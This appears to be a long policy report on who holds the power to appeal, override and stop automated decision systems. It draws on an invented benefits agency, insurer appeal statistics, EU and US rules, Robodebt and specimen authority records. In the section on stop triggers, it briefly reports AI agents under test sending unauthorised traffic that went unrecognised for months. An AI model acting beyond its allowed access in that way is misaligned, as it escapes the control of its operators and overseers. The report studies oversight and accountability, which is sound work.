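A different model may catch some mistakes that the original repeats, provided it doesn't share the original's weaknesses. If the first model wrongly holds 1,000 claims, a second model that recognises 70% of wrongful holds, and whose errors are unrelated to the first's, would release 700 of them. But if the vendor trained both models on the same past decisions, the second might wrongly hold nearly all 1,000 too.

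Article 22(3) of the GDPR guarantees human intervention, so a second model can't be the only appeal against an automated decision based on a contract or consent. If a statute authorises the decision instead, as would be likely at a benefits agency, the statute must provide its own suitable safeguards.

A reasonable compromise is to let the automated step grant an appeal but never reject one. Claimants whose cases contain simple errors would get their money quickly, and a person would review all other appeals. The agency would still have to check a sample of the appeals granted automatically, because some would be granted by mistake.

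### What reversal rates show about mistakes

Some of the largest datasets on appeals come from American health insurance. Many insurers require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Some use AI to review requests, but the figures below don't separate those cases from the rest. Most of the figures are for Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide coverage under Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people.

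The health research organisation KFF analysed insurers' 2024 data in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and large insurers' 2025 data in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, examined requests for short-term nursing care after a hospital stay in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026).

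| Source and requests covered | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|
| KFF, Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, fully or partly |
| KFF, large Medicare Advantage insurers, non-urgent requests, 2025 | Not given | 67% |
| KFF, large insurers managing Medicaid (public cover for people on low incomes), non-urgent requests, 2025 | Not given | 47% |
| KFF, large insurers on the federal marketplace for individual cover, non-urgent requests, 2025 | Not given | 43% |
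| HHS Office of Inspector General, skilled nursing care, 19 Medicare Advantage insurers, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |

The 80.7% in the first row is the share of appealed denials that insurers reversed, so it doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 of those denials, and nobody appealed the other 3.6 million. Insurers reversed about 380,000, or 9.3% of all denials.

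Even if every appeal had the right result, the error rate could therefore be anywhere from 9.3%, if all the unappealed denials were correct, to 97.8%, if all of them were wrong. The reversal rate can't narrow that range, because people who appeal may have stronger cases, more helpful doctors or more energy than people who don't. As KFF points out, a reversal may also mean that the first request lacked a document, in which case the insurer could have been right to refuse it on the evidence it had.

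The appeal process affects the rate too. A Medicare Advantage insurer that rejects an appeal must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, while the other two markets in the table have no automatic external medical review. According to KFF, the Inspector General suggested that this requirement makes Medicare Advantage insurers examine their denials more closely at the first appeal, which could help explain why they reverse more of them. A high reversal rate can therefore reflect careful appeals as well as careless first decisions. Rates also differ by insurer and type of care. The American Hospital Association's summary of a companion report by the Inspector General gives an overall reversal rate of 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, with rates for some insurers ranging from 14% to 86%.

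A random sample of denials gives a much better estimate of errors than the reversal rate on appeal. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the Inspector General's experts examined 250 denials from one week in June 2019 and estimated that 13% of denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. In an earlier report, the same office found that insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that people appealed between 2014 and 2016. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different years and the older one includes refusals to pay for care already given. Still, the gap between them shows how misleading a reversal rate could be.

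Even an error rate of 13% can leave many mistakes uncorrected. Insurers denied 1.5 million requests in 2018 and reversed 86,193 of those denials on appeal. If 13% of that year's denials were also wrong, insurers made about 195,000 mistakes, and appeals corrected fewer than half of them.

The invented agency could estimate its own errors in the same way. Suppose 500 of the 4,750 people whose claims stay on hold appeal, and 400 of them win, a reversal rate of 80%. The agency then re-examines a random 200 of the 4,250 unappealed claims and finds that 20 were wrongly held. That suggests about 425 mistakes among the unappealed claims and about 825 in total, or 17% of the 4,750. More than half of the wrongly held claims would belong to people who never appealed.

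### What to record about appeals

The agency's authority record should name the office that hears appeals and state whether a person or an automated step considers them first. It should also give the deadline and list the evidence the appeal officer may demand, including the inputs behind a score and answers from the vendor. The claimant needs the name of that office in her decision letter, because a public register may have no field for appeals.

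The record also has to list what the appeal officer may change, because releasing a hold, paying the arrears, correcting the data and altering the cut-off are separate powers. If an officer can release a claim but can't correct the data, the model may put the same person on hold again the next month.

The agency should record an appeal officer's independence in more detail than "a different member of staff". The record should include whether she took part in the first decision, whether she sees the score before forming a view, who manages her, and whether her targets reward her for keeping claims on hold. Houston's teachers could make their final argument to the school board, but the board was also monitoring whether the district removed enough teachers with low scores. A record that included the board's role in hearings but omitted this monitoring would have made the procedure look more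 independent than it was.

Each appeal's decision record should show who or what made the original decision, so that the agency can find patterns. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the contractor naviHealth had handled half of the nursing requests, and that insurers reversed 97% of the contractor's denials that people appealed. A reversal rate for the whole programme would not have shown this. The Office questioned whether insurers were training and supervising their contractors properly, and recommended that Medicare's administrators regularly collect data on individual requests, including which contractor handled them.

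After reversing a decision, the agency has to decide what to do about similar cases. If the appeal officer discovers that the model confused two women with the same name, the officer can release the claim under appeal, but the same fault may have affected 300 others. An office must have the power to find those claims, reopen them and have the matching rule corrected. The authority record should name that office and set a deadline for it to report how many claims it reopened and changed.

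Reopening similar cases is harder when the system compares people with one another. The Houston district warned its teachers that correcting one score could change everyone else's. A teacher might then lose a satisfactory rating because a colleague won an appeal. Before the first appeal, the institution should decide whether a correction may make anyone else's result worse, and record who has the authority to allow it.

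## The power to stop a system, and the official who answers for it

If an appeal shows that a model has mixed up two women with the same name, the invented agency can pay the claimant and reopen similar cases. But the model will keep mixing people up until somebody corrects it or switches it off. An override changes the result in one case, while a stop suspends or withdraws the system for everyone, including people who haven't claimed yet.

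Overriding a hold and stopping the model also require different knowledge. A reviewer can override a hold after reading one file, but someone deciding whether to stop the model needs to know how often it is wrong across all the files. Suppose an update raises the agency's holds from 100 to 400 a week, and nearly all the extra holds are mistakes. If ten reviewers share the files, each could release every wrongful hold she reads without learning that the other nine are finding the same problem. The model could then keep running for months even if the reviewers were excellent.

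While the model is off, the agency may pay fraudulent claims that the model would have caught, and honest claimants may wait longer. These risks are a good reason to give the power to stop the model to someone senior, but senior managers rarely read case files, so they depend on others to tell them that something is wrong.

### What a usable stop needs

Someone must be able to suspend an AI system, as FedScoop's commentary on federal agencies argues. Granting that power in a job description isn't enough. The person who holds it also needs a defined trigger for using it, freedom to act without permission from those who benefit from the system, a way to keep work going while the system is off, and a test of these arrangements.

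A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, under which the holder must stop the system or explain in writing why not. Suppose agency staff re-examine 50 random holds every week and normally find that about 10% were wrong. The agency could set the trigger at 12 or more wrongful holds. If the true error rate stayed at 10%, chance alone would set off the trigger in about 0.3% of weeks, or roughly once every six years. If a bad update raised the rate to 40%, there would be a more than 99% chance of reaching the trigger in the first week. A smaller increase would usually take longer to detect, because an error rate of 20% would set off the trigger in only about 29% of weeks.

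Without a trigger, people can see a warning and not act on it. *Who Can Say No?* reports that engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised traffic from agents under test in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The paper compares a good trigger to the rules that halt stock trading at a level fixed in advance, so nobody has to choose the level during a panic.

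One person should hold the power to stop a system, with a deputy for absences. If a committee that meets monthly holds it instead, an update installed the day after a meeting could wrongly put about 1,200 people on hold before the committee discusses it.

Whoever holds the power to stop a system shouldn't need permission from people who benefit while it runs. At the agency, these might include the manager who promised the minister savings from fraud detection and a vendor that charges for each claim scored. *Who Can Say No?* cites Toyota's production lines, where any worker may pull a cord to stop the factory and nobody may punish them for it. The paper suggests asking who can dismiss the outside supervisors of AI companies and who pays their pensions. At the agency, the equivalent question is who writes the holder's appraisal. The holder also needs a practical way to stop the model, and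 may not have one if only the vendor can switch it off.

A fallback determines what happens to the 2,000 or so claims that arrive each week. The agency could pay claims without scoring them and have its reviewers check a random 100, the number the model normally holds. They would probably catch less fraud, but no faulty score would delay a payment. The fallback also has to cover claims already on hold, because switching off the model doesn't release them.

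Finally, the agency has to test the stop. The holder could give the order without warning and time how long it takes. If the order takes three working days to reach the vendor's engineers, the model will score another 1,200 claims in the meantime. *Who Can Say No?* calls a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". According to the paper, it is better for an institution to admit that it has never stopped anything than to describe a process. The paper also warns against treating the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops can reflect either vigilance or poor work earlier on. It considers the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative.

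### The EU duty to suspend a system

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires a deployer of a high-risk system to monitor it according to the vendor's instructions. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the vendor or distributor and the national supervisory authority. The Act takes its concept of risk from product-safety law, which covers harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for a product's purpose. An occasional wrongful hold therefore wouldn't oblige the agency to suspend its model, but a pattern of wrongful holds against self-employed people might.

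The word "may" sets a fairly low bar, and the deployer doesn't need the vendor to agree. But the duty falls on the deployer as a whole, and Article 26(5) doesn't require it to name the person who decides that a risk exists. Suppose a reviewer reports the pattern on 3 March, her manager asks the vendor about it, and the vendor replies on 28 April that the scores are working as designed. The agency arguably had reason to suspend the model eight weeks earlier, but nobody there was responsible for deciding whether it did.

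Article 26(5) also doesn't specify a fallback or who may restart the system. The EU has postponed the duty for deployers of Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, which gives the agency time to settle both questions.

### Discontinuation and waivers in the US

US federal agencies already have a duty to discontinue some AI systems under memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memorandum's strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if a person oversees each decision. OMB presumes that fraud detection in government services is high-impact, so the invented agency's model would probably qualify if the agency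 were a US federal one.

By 3 April 2026, agencies had to document seven minimum practices for every high-impact use:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment
- continued monitoring
- training for operators
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

If a use doesn't meet these requirements, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". It must also have a plan for discontinuing a system that performs badly, and if it can't properly reduce the risks, it must stop using the system.

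An agency can avoid the requirements in two ways. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, though OMB gives no figure for "limited". The chief AI officer may also waive a requirement for a particular system by determining in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this power to a subordinate and may revoke a waiver at any time. The officer must also certify each waiver annually and report it to OMB within 30 days. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver with its justification.

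These conditions make for a good record because they produce a name, a date and a reason. But the second ground for a waiver rewards agencies that have no fallback. An agency that has kept its old way of checking claims can stop a faulty model with modest disruption, but one that has dismissed the staff who did that work can truthfully say that stopping the model would impede critical operations.

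OMB makes agencies and their chief AI officers responsible for terminating non-compliant AI, but does not state whether the officer can stop a system if the person running the programme objects. The officer must also promote AI adoption. MeriTalk, a news site for government technology staff, quotes a White House fact sheet that describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". An officer whose success depends on wider use of AI may find it awkward to switch a system off.

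The official who accepts the risk of a particular system faces a similar conflict. That official must sign the impact assessment, and OMB encourages agencies to choose someone who is accountable for the programme's results. Such a person probably understands the work best but also gains if it continues. To offset this, a reviewer in the agency who took no part in developing the system must examine the assessment, and the official receives the reviewer's comments before signing. OMB doesn't require the official to respond to them.

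The memorandum replaced guidance from the Biden administration, and the Federation of American Scientists still treated it as current in 2026. The group has found that agencies and vendors can struggle to work out when in a purchase to assess risks. OMB excludes national security systems from the memorandum and exempts intelligence agencies from the minimum practices. It also states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant couldn't use it to get a court to stop the model.

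### How Robodebt kept running

Some officials knew of a legal flaw in Australia's Robodebt scheme before it began. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to figures from Mortgage Business, a trade publication.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) describes the method. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which administered benefits, took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, DHS invited the person to prove that they hadn't under-reported their income, and demanded money back if they couldn't.

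Averaging fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. She has earned A$26,000, so her average is A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. She might disprove this with old payslips, but that wouldn't change how the system treated anyone else. Before Christmas 2016, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

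In 2014, the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, received internal legal advice that averaging might not comply with the legislation. SBS, a public broadcaster, quotes Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, as concluding that DSS did not give DHS this advice. But DSS did tell DHS about its concerns, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, then intentionally misled DSS officials by telling them that the scheme wouldn't involve averaging.

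More warnings followed while the scheme was running. In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz gave draft advice that averaging was unlawful. The Canberra Times reports that the advice stayed in DSS's legal branch for many months, and that one of the branch's lawyers described a culture of "reticence or fear" about raising problems. The department never had the advice finalised, and its secretary said she learned of it only in November 2019, according to Lawyers Weekly. JURIST's *Australia royal commission* (2023) reports that a lawyer who became DSS's chief counsel in 2019 knew about the 2014 and 2018 advice and another from March 2019, but did not raise them because he thought they were no longer significant.

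Several bodies could have ended the scheme or brought its end closer.

| Body | What it could have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee | Refuse approval in March 2015 | It approved a proposal that disclosed neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle |
| DHS | Suspend the scheme | It paused the scheme in January 2017, then resumed it |
| DSS | Tell ministers and the Ombudsman that the scheme lacked a legal basis | It dropped its objection in 2015, and a senior official misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
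| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Report that the scheme was unlawful | In April 2017 he found that it complied with legislation and policy |
| The courts | Rule on averaging | No ruling against the scheme came until 2019 |

DHS had the power to stop the scheme and used it, but for the wrong problem. It paused the scheme to improve recipients' experience and resumed it after the Ombudsman found it lawful. The Ombudsman had relied on information from the departments he was investigating. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had left the 2014 advice out of the first reply to him and later made statements about it that she knew were misleading. An institution should therefore record who may restart a system, and on whose evidence, as carefully as it records who may stop it.

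By 2018 the Ombudsman was less certain. The New Daily (2023) quotes a letter in which his office told DSS that only parliament or a federal court could settle whether averaging was legal. Neither department had to suspend the scheme while the question was open. In September 2019, about 13 months after the Clayton Utz draft, the Solicitor-General, the government's second-highest law officer, advised that aspects of averaging broke the law, and the scheme stopped soon afterwards.

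The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of which would make draft legal advice like DSS's harder to ignore. A department would have to get draft advice finalised within three months of receiving it, or record its reasons for not doing so. DSS would have had to do one or the other by November 2018. But none of the 57 recommendations gives a named official the power or the duty to halt an automated scheme. The Commission asked the government to consider a body that would monitor and audit automated decisions, but did not propose giving it the power to suspend them.

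### What Australia has done since

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income, cancelled those it had based on averaging, and repaid the money it had collected. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports a further settlement of A$475 million, subject to court approval, which brought the total for repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion. DHS had expected the scheme to save about A$1 billion.

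According to Services Australia, as DHS is now called, the government published its response to the Royal Commission in November 2023. By February 2026 the government had implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman, and most of those on government lawyers. Five of the budget recommendations require, among other things, that a proposal state whether it needs new legislation and include any legal advice on that question. The general law on automated decisions is still only planned.

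Holding individuals to account took longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which decided in 2024 to take no action. An inspector then found that the NACC's commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent delegate reopened the matter. In March 2026 the NACC found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not. It referred nobody for prosecution because the admissible evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece in Independent Australia, criticises the NACC for hearing 39 witnesses in private and accepting their accounts too readily. The NACC had already said that the law requires private hearings unless exceptional circumstances justify public ones.

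Scott Morrison, the Social Services minister in 2015, was one of the four people cleared of corrupt conduct. A briefing that February had told him that averaging would need new legislation, according to the Royal Commission, but the later proposal to Cabinet did not mention this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that he had relied on his department's assurance, since the proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio in that budget. It considered ministers ultimately responsible for what they bring to Cabinet, though this did not necessarily imply a personal failing. Agencies create the same gap between responsibility and knowledge when they name a senior official to answer for systems that the official has no time to examine.

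### Three ways to name an accountable official

Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government, which took effect in September 2024, requires agencies to designate accountable officials and notify the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy. These officials answer for how their agency implements the policy rather than for each system. The second version, in force since December 2025, also requires a designated owner for each AI use within its scope. An owner can be asked about a particular model, but the policy doesn't by itself give that person the power to stop it against a superior's wishes.

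American chief AI officers have more specific powers over waivers and high-impact classifications. OMB requires them to be senior enough to deal regularly with the agency's leadership, and agencies must notify OMB within 30 days when the officer changes or the post becomes vacant. But one officer may cover hundreds of uses, so the named officer may not know how a particular model behaves. Canada asks a department's deputy head to approve some high-impact systems before launch, but this also leaves open who must stop them later.

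The UK's Senior Managers Regime links named people at financial firms to defined jobs. It began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other regulated firms. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the firm must keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. If a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator may take action against the manager, but must prove that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or end the breach.

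| | Australia's AI policy | US chief AI officers | UK Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the named person answers for | Implementing the policy or, since the second version, a particular AI use | An agency's AI governance and its promotion of AI | A defined part of the firm's business |
| Express power to stop a system | None in the policy | Shared responsibility for terminating non-compliant uses | None, but doing nothing may fail the test of reasonable steps |
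| Personal penalty | None in the policy | None in the memorandum | A fine or a ban |

The evidence on the UK regime is encouraging but weak. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's own 2020 evaluation, about 95% of surveyed firms reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. This kind of survey can't show whether misconduct fell, and the firms were answering their regulator.

In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB oversaw its supplier adequately. The regulator was able to connect a system's failure to one manager's conduct, but it took five years.

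Other British guidance deliberately divides the work. The ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, which is under review, gives separate duties to a product manager, developers, compliance staff and the people who use an AI system's output, with senior management responsible overall. This realistically describes how institutions build and use AI, but if a claimant gets a false explanation, each person involved can blame another.

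### For and against naming one person

*Who Can Say No?* asks institutions for an answer that outsiders can check. It should include a person's name, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that others can measure, and either a stop that somebody has used or tested or an admission that nobody has. For the invented agency, a complete answer might be: "Ruth Adler has been able to suspend the scoring model since 1 March. She received four requests to do so last year and granted one. We last tested the stop on 12 May." Even if a communications team wrote this answer, a journalist could check it and show if it was false.

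The main argument for naming an official is that staff who find a fault know whom to tell, and the official can't later claim that it was another department's job. Robodebt partly supports this argument. Lawyers at DSS had advice that the scheme was unlawful, but nobody there had to act on it by a certain date. But even if DHS had made one official responsible for the scheme in 2015, that official would not have seen the legal advice DSS held. The named official therefore also needs a right to receive unfavourable advice, and staff need a duty to send it.

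Nobody has yet evaluated the paper's four proposed requirements, and three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist of technology, raised the best-known worry about naming the person who answers for a system. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human is blamed for a system they had little control over. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person takes blame that might otherwise fall on the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received a signal to close, and the operators wrongly took it to mean that the valve had closed. Later accounts stressed operator error, though the designers had chosen what the light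 showed.

At the invented agency, the reviewer whose name appears on a wrongful hold is the obvious person to blame in this way, though she may have had only 21 minutes for the file and no power over the threshold. A senior official can end up in the same position. For example, a chief AI officer who has to ask the programme's head before suspending anything would be convenient to dismiss after a scandal.

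The political theorist Dennis Thompson, who named the problem of many hands in 1980, started from the opposite difficulty, that nobody may end up taking the blame. Like Bovens after him, he preferred to judge each official by their own contribution, and he would also consider excuses such as ignorance or pressure. He later argued for making someone responsible in advance for correcting the organisational defects that allow such failures.

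An institution can reconcile Thompson and Elish by naming a person for each power instead of one person for the whole system. Reviewers would answer for the files they had time to study, the manager would answer for the threshold, and the person with the power to stop the model would answer for leaving it on after the trigger was met. To avoid creating a crumple zone, the institution can ask what each person could have changed on the day and hold no one responsible for a power that somebody else had.

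Even so, an official who fears blame for every wrongful hold may switch off a useful model at the first complaint, while one who fears blame for disruption may never use the stop. *Who Can Say No?* acknowledges this danger and compares it to a surgeon keeping his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. The paper proposes judging the decision by the evidence available at the time and by whether the official answered warnings in writing. It concedes that this reduces the problem without removing it, and that some failures don't trace back to one person.

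Written answers to warnings can also shift responsibility to a more senior official. Suppose the official who can stop an agency's model asks for a fallback in January and again in March, and the chief executive refuses both times because of the cost. In May the model fails, and the official leaves it on for two weeks because the agency has no other way to process claims. If the agency kept the two refusals on file, the chief executive should answer for most of that delay.

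## What an authority record contains and how it is kept

If a chief executive refuses an official's requests for a fallback in January and March, the official can prove it later only if somebody filed both answers where an investigator would look. Nobody knows in January which papers will matter in May, so an institution has to decide in advance what to keep.

### A method borrowed from judicial review

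*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. Judges generally examine how an official made a decision, not whether the result was right. They ask whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, had the facts right and avoided any appearance of bias. They also ask whether the official made the decision personally, because someone whom the law nominates as decision-maker may take advice but can't hand the whole decision to someone else. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, so a judge may have to assess the process without the official's own explanation.

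Cobbe and colleagues argue that the same approach suits models that nobody can fully explain. Suppose the invented benefits agency's model uses claimants' postcodes. A court judging whether postcode was relevant would want to know who chose it as an input, which past claims the vendor trained the model on, and what the reviewer saw. It would not need to know how the model combines postcode with the other inputs. A list of inputs isn't enough, though, because a model can use one fact as a stand-in for another that the agency never meant it to consider.

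They call a process reviewable if people keep suitable records throughout it, and they divide the process into four stages and twelve steps.

| Stage | Steps | What the invented agency might keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Minutes of the meeting that chose to score claims, with the options it rejected |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | The vendor's account of its training data and of its test results for self-employed claimants |
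| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Scores, cut-offs, what reviewers saw and did, and the letters that followed |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who examined the system, what they found and what the agency gave them |

Most earlier accounts of the steps in machine learning concentrated on the model. Cobbe and colleagues added the commissioning and investigation stages, which matter here because managers decide during commissioning whether to have a model at all.

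Vendors hide some information on purpose, and outsiders can't follow some of the rest without technical training. Cobbe and colleagues add a more ordinary cause, unwitting opacity, in which the people running a system don't think to record something. At the agency, the reason for choosing a cut-off of 80 could easily go unrecorded.

If an institution recorded everything, an investigator might never find the one relevant entry among millions. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want information to be relevant to whoever will ask for it, accurate and complete, proportionate to the scrutiny it has to support, and comprehensible to its readers. They leave the choice of particular records to each institution and did not test the framework on a working system. They ask for documented approvals by managers while developers build a model, but none of the framework's twelve steps includes a list of who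 held which power on which day.

### Records about a system and records from it

Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records about a system, such as manuals and delegations, which mostly describe what ought to happen, from records produced by the system, which show what did happen. An investigator needs both. For example, the agency's manual might state that reviewers read every held claim, while the logs show that they opened 500 of 5,000. Cobbe and colleagues consider it essential to record what people actually do, because daily practice tends to drift from written procedure.

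An authority record describes the system. The system itself produces most of a decision record, since software can store the score and the time automatically, but a person still has to type the reason. Chappidi and colleagues call these passive and active measures, respectively. Staff can forget an active entry, or write something convenient in it, more easily than they can alter an automatic timestamp.

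### A specimen authority record

On 14 April 2026 the agency's record for its scoring model might look like this. The laws, delegations and people are all invented.

| Power | Holder | Legal basis | Limits | Deputy | Held since | Review by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the cut-off | Head of claims integrity (Daniel Roth) | Delegation 14 | Up to 5 points a year, after counting the claims affected | Ines Laval, who may raise the cut-off but not lower it | 1 Sept 2024 | 1 Sept 2026 |
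| Decide a claim | Claims officers (staff list A) | Benefits Act, s. 12 | Own region only | Another claims officer | 1 Jan 2024 | 1 Jan 2027 |
| Release a held claim | Reviewers (staff list B) | Delegation 15 | Claims up to €500 a month | Team leader, who also releases larger claims | 1 June 2025 | 1 June 2026 |
| Reverse a decision | Appeals officer (Tomas Brandt) | Benefits Act, s. 31 | May pay arrears and correct data, but not change the cut-off | Second appeals officer (Clara Voss) | 1 Oct 2025 | 1 Oct 2026 |
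| Stop the model | Director of operations (Ruth Adler) | Delegation 16 | Must tell the chief executive the same day | Head of IT (Paul Stern) | 1 Mar 2025 | 1 Mar 2027 |

The legal basis lets a tribunal check whether the agency could give someone the power. The limits need the most care, because Roth and Laval can both "set the cut-off", but only Roth can put more people on hold. On the review date, somebody needs to check that the entry is still true. For a standing instruction to an AI agent, an expiry date would be safer.

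### A specimen decision record

The agency would also keep an entry for each held claim. This one concerns a claimant whose score was 77.

| Field | Entry | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No. 48213, €420 a month | Software |
| Model version | 3.2 | Software |
| Cut-off in force | 75, under change no. 9 | Software |
| Score | 77 | Software |
| Evidence shown | Claim form and tax record (opened), two payslips (not opened) | Software |
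| Reviewer | Lena Moser | Software, from her login |
| Time | Model placed the hold on 13 April 2026 at 02:15; reviewer had the file open on 14 April from 10:42 to 10:49 | Software |
| Action | Confirmed the hold | Reviewer |
| Reason | "Declared income is €310 below the tax record." | Reviewer |
| Route of appeal | Appeals office, by 14 May 2026 | Software |

"Evidence shown" has to mean what was on Moser's screen that morning. If the tax office corrects its record in June, a link to the live database would make her look careless for missing a figure she never saw.

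Claims that the model doesn't hold need a much shorter entry with the score, model version, cut-off and date. The agency needs these entries because, without saved scores, the manager who accepted the lower cut-off could not have counted last year's claims that scored between 75 and 79.

### Tracing one hold to the person who lowered the cut-off

The case file names Moser, who had the power to release this claim because it was worth less than €500 a month. But the claim's score of 77 would not have led to a hold under the old cut-off of 80. An investigator can follow the reference in the decision record to find out who was responsible for changing the cut-off.

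1. The decision record refers to change no. 9, so the investigator looks up that entry in the log of settings.
2. The entry is dated 9 February 2026. The vendor proposed lowering the cut-off from 80 to 75, and somebody at the agency accepted. The field for the expected number of extra holds is blank.
3. The login belongs to Ines Laval, who was standing in while Roth was on leave.
4. The authority record for 9 February allowed Laval to raise the cut-off but not to lower it.

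So nobody with the power to lower the cut-off had lowered it. The change was adding about 2,000 holds a year, and by mid-April it had put roughly 350 people's claims on hold. A court might have to settle whether those holds were valid, but the agency could identify every affected claim that afternoon. The problem would not have been visible in either record alone, because Moser's entry and the delegation to Laval were both in order.

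This works only if the agency never overwrites old entries. Suppose Roth leaves on 30 April and a clerk replaces his name with his successor's. A lawyer who asks in September who controlled the cut-off in February would get the name of someone who didn't work there then. The clerk should give Roth's entry an end date and add a new entry for his successor below it.

Each entry also needs to show when it was written, as well as when the power began. Otherwise a manager who discovered the mistake on 20 April could add a line allowing Laval to lower the cut-off "from 1 February", and the record would look as though she had had that power all along.

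### What a responsibility chart leaves out

Many organisations already keep a RACI chart, which lists tasks down one side and roles across the top. Letters in the cells show whether a role is responsible for doing the task (R), accountable for it (A), consulted beforehand (C) or informed afterwards (I). The usual rule allows only one A for each task. The agency's chart might look like this.

| Task | Vendor | Head of claims integrity | Reviewers | Director of operations |
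|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update the model | R | A | I | C |
| Set the cut-off | C | A and R | I | I |
| Check held claims | None | A | R | I |

The chart assigns work rather than powers. Reviewers get an R for checking held claims whether or not they can release any. Rarely used powers, such as stopping the model, may be missing because they aren't part of anyone's regular work. The chart also has no place for limits, a legal basis, a deputy or a date, so Laval wouldn't appear on it, and it would have looked the same before and after 9 February.

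"Accountable" can also mislead. In a RACI chart, it is normal for the accountable person to leave all the work to the people marked responsible. But if a statute names that person as the decision-maker, English administrative law may treat the same arrangement as an unlawful delegation.

The chart does show whom the decision-maker has to consult first, which the specimen authority record leaves out. If someone who knew about self-employed claimants had been marked C for "set the cut-off", the manager would have had to consult that person before accepting the vendor's update. An agency could add this requirement to the limits in its authority record and keep the chart for planning work, where it is quick to use and familiar.

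### Names or job titles

Laws and delegations usually give powers to offices, so a record that lists job titles stays correct when people leave. Leaving out names also helps protect staff from angry claimants who might look for them online. But an entry that reads "appeals officer" looks complete even if the post has been empty for five months. Titles can also become meaningless after a reorganisation, when nobody remembers who the head of claims integrity was or which team took over the work.

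Names make it possible to ask a particular person what happened. They are also necessary for judging officials by what each contributed, as Bovens wanted. But names go out of date faster than titles, and they expose junior staff such as Moser to blame for their superiors' decisions.

The agency can record the office in one list and keep a second list of who held each office and when, including deputies and vacancies. Auditors and tribunals would see both lists. The claimant's letter could name the appeals office and give a reference number for the reviewer, which staff could match to a name if a tribunal asked.

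### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require some of these records, but few of the names of people who hold decision authority. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use.

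Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Article does not expressly require names. The agency's logs could arguably comply if they recorded every score and error message without naming Moser or Laval.

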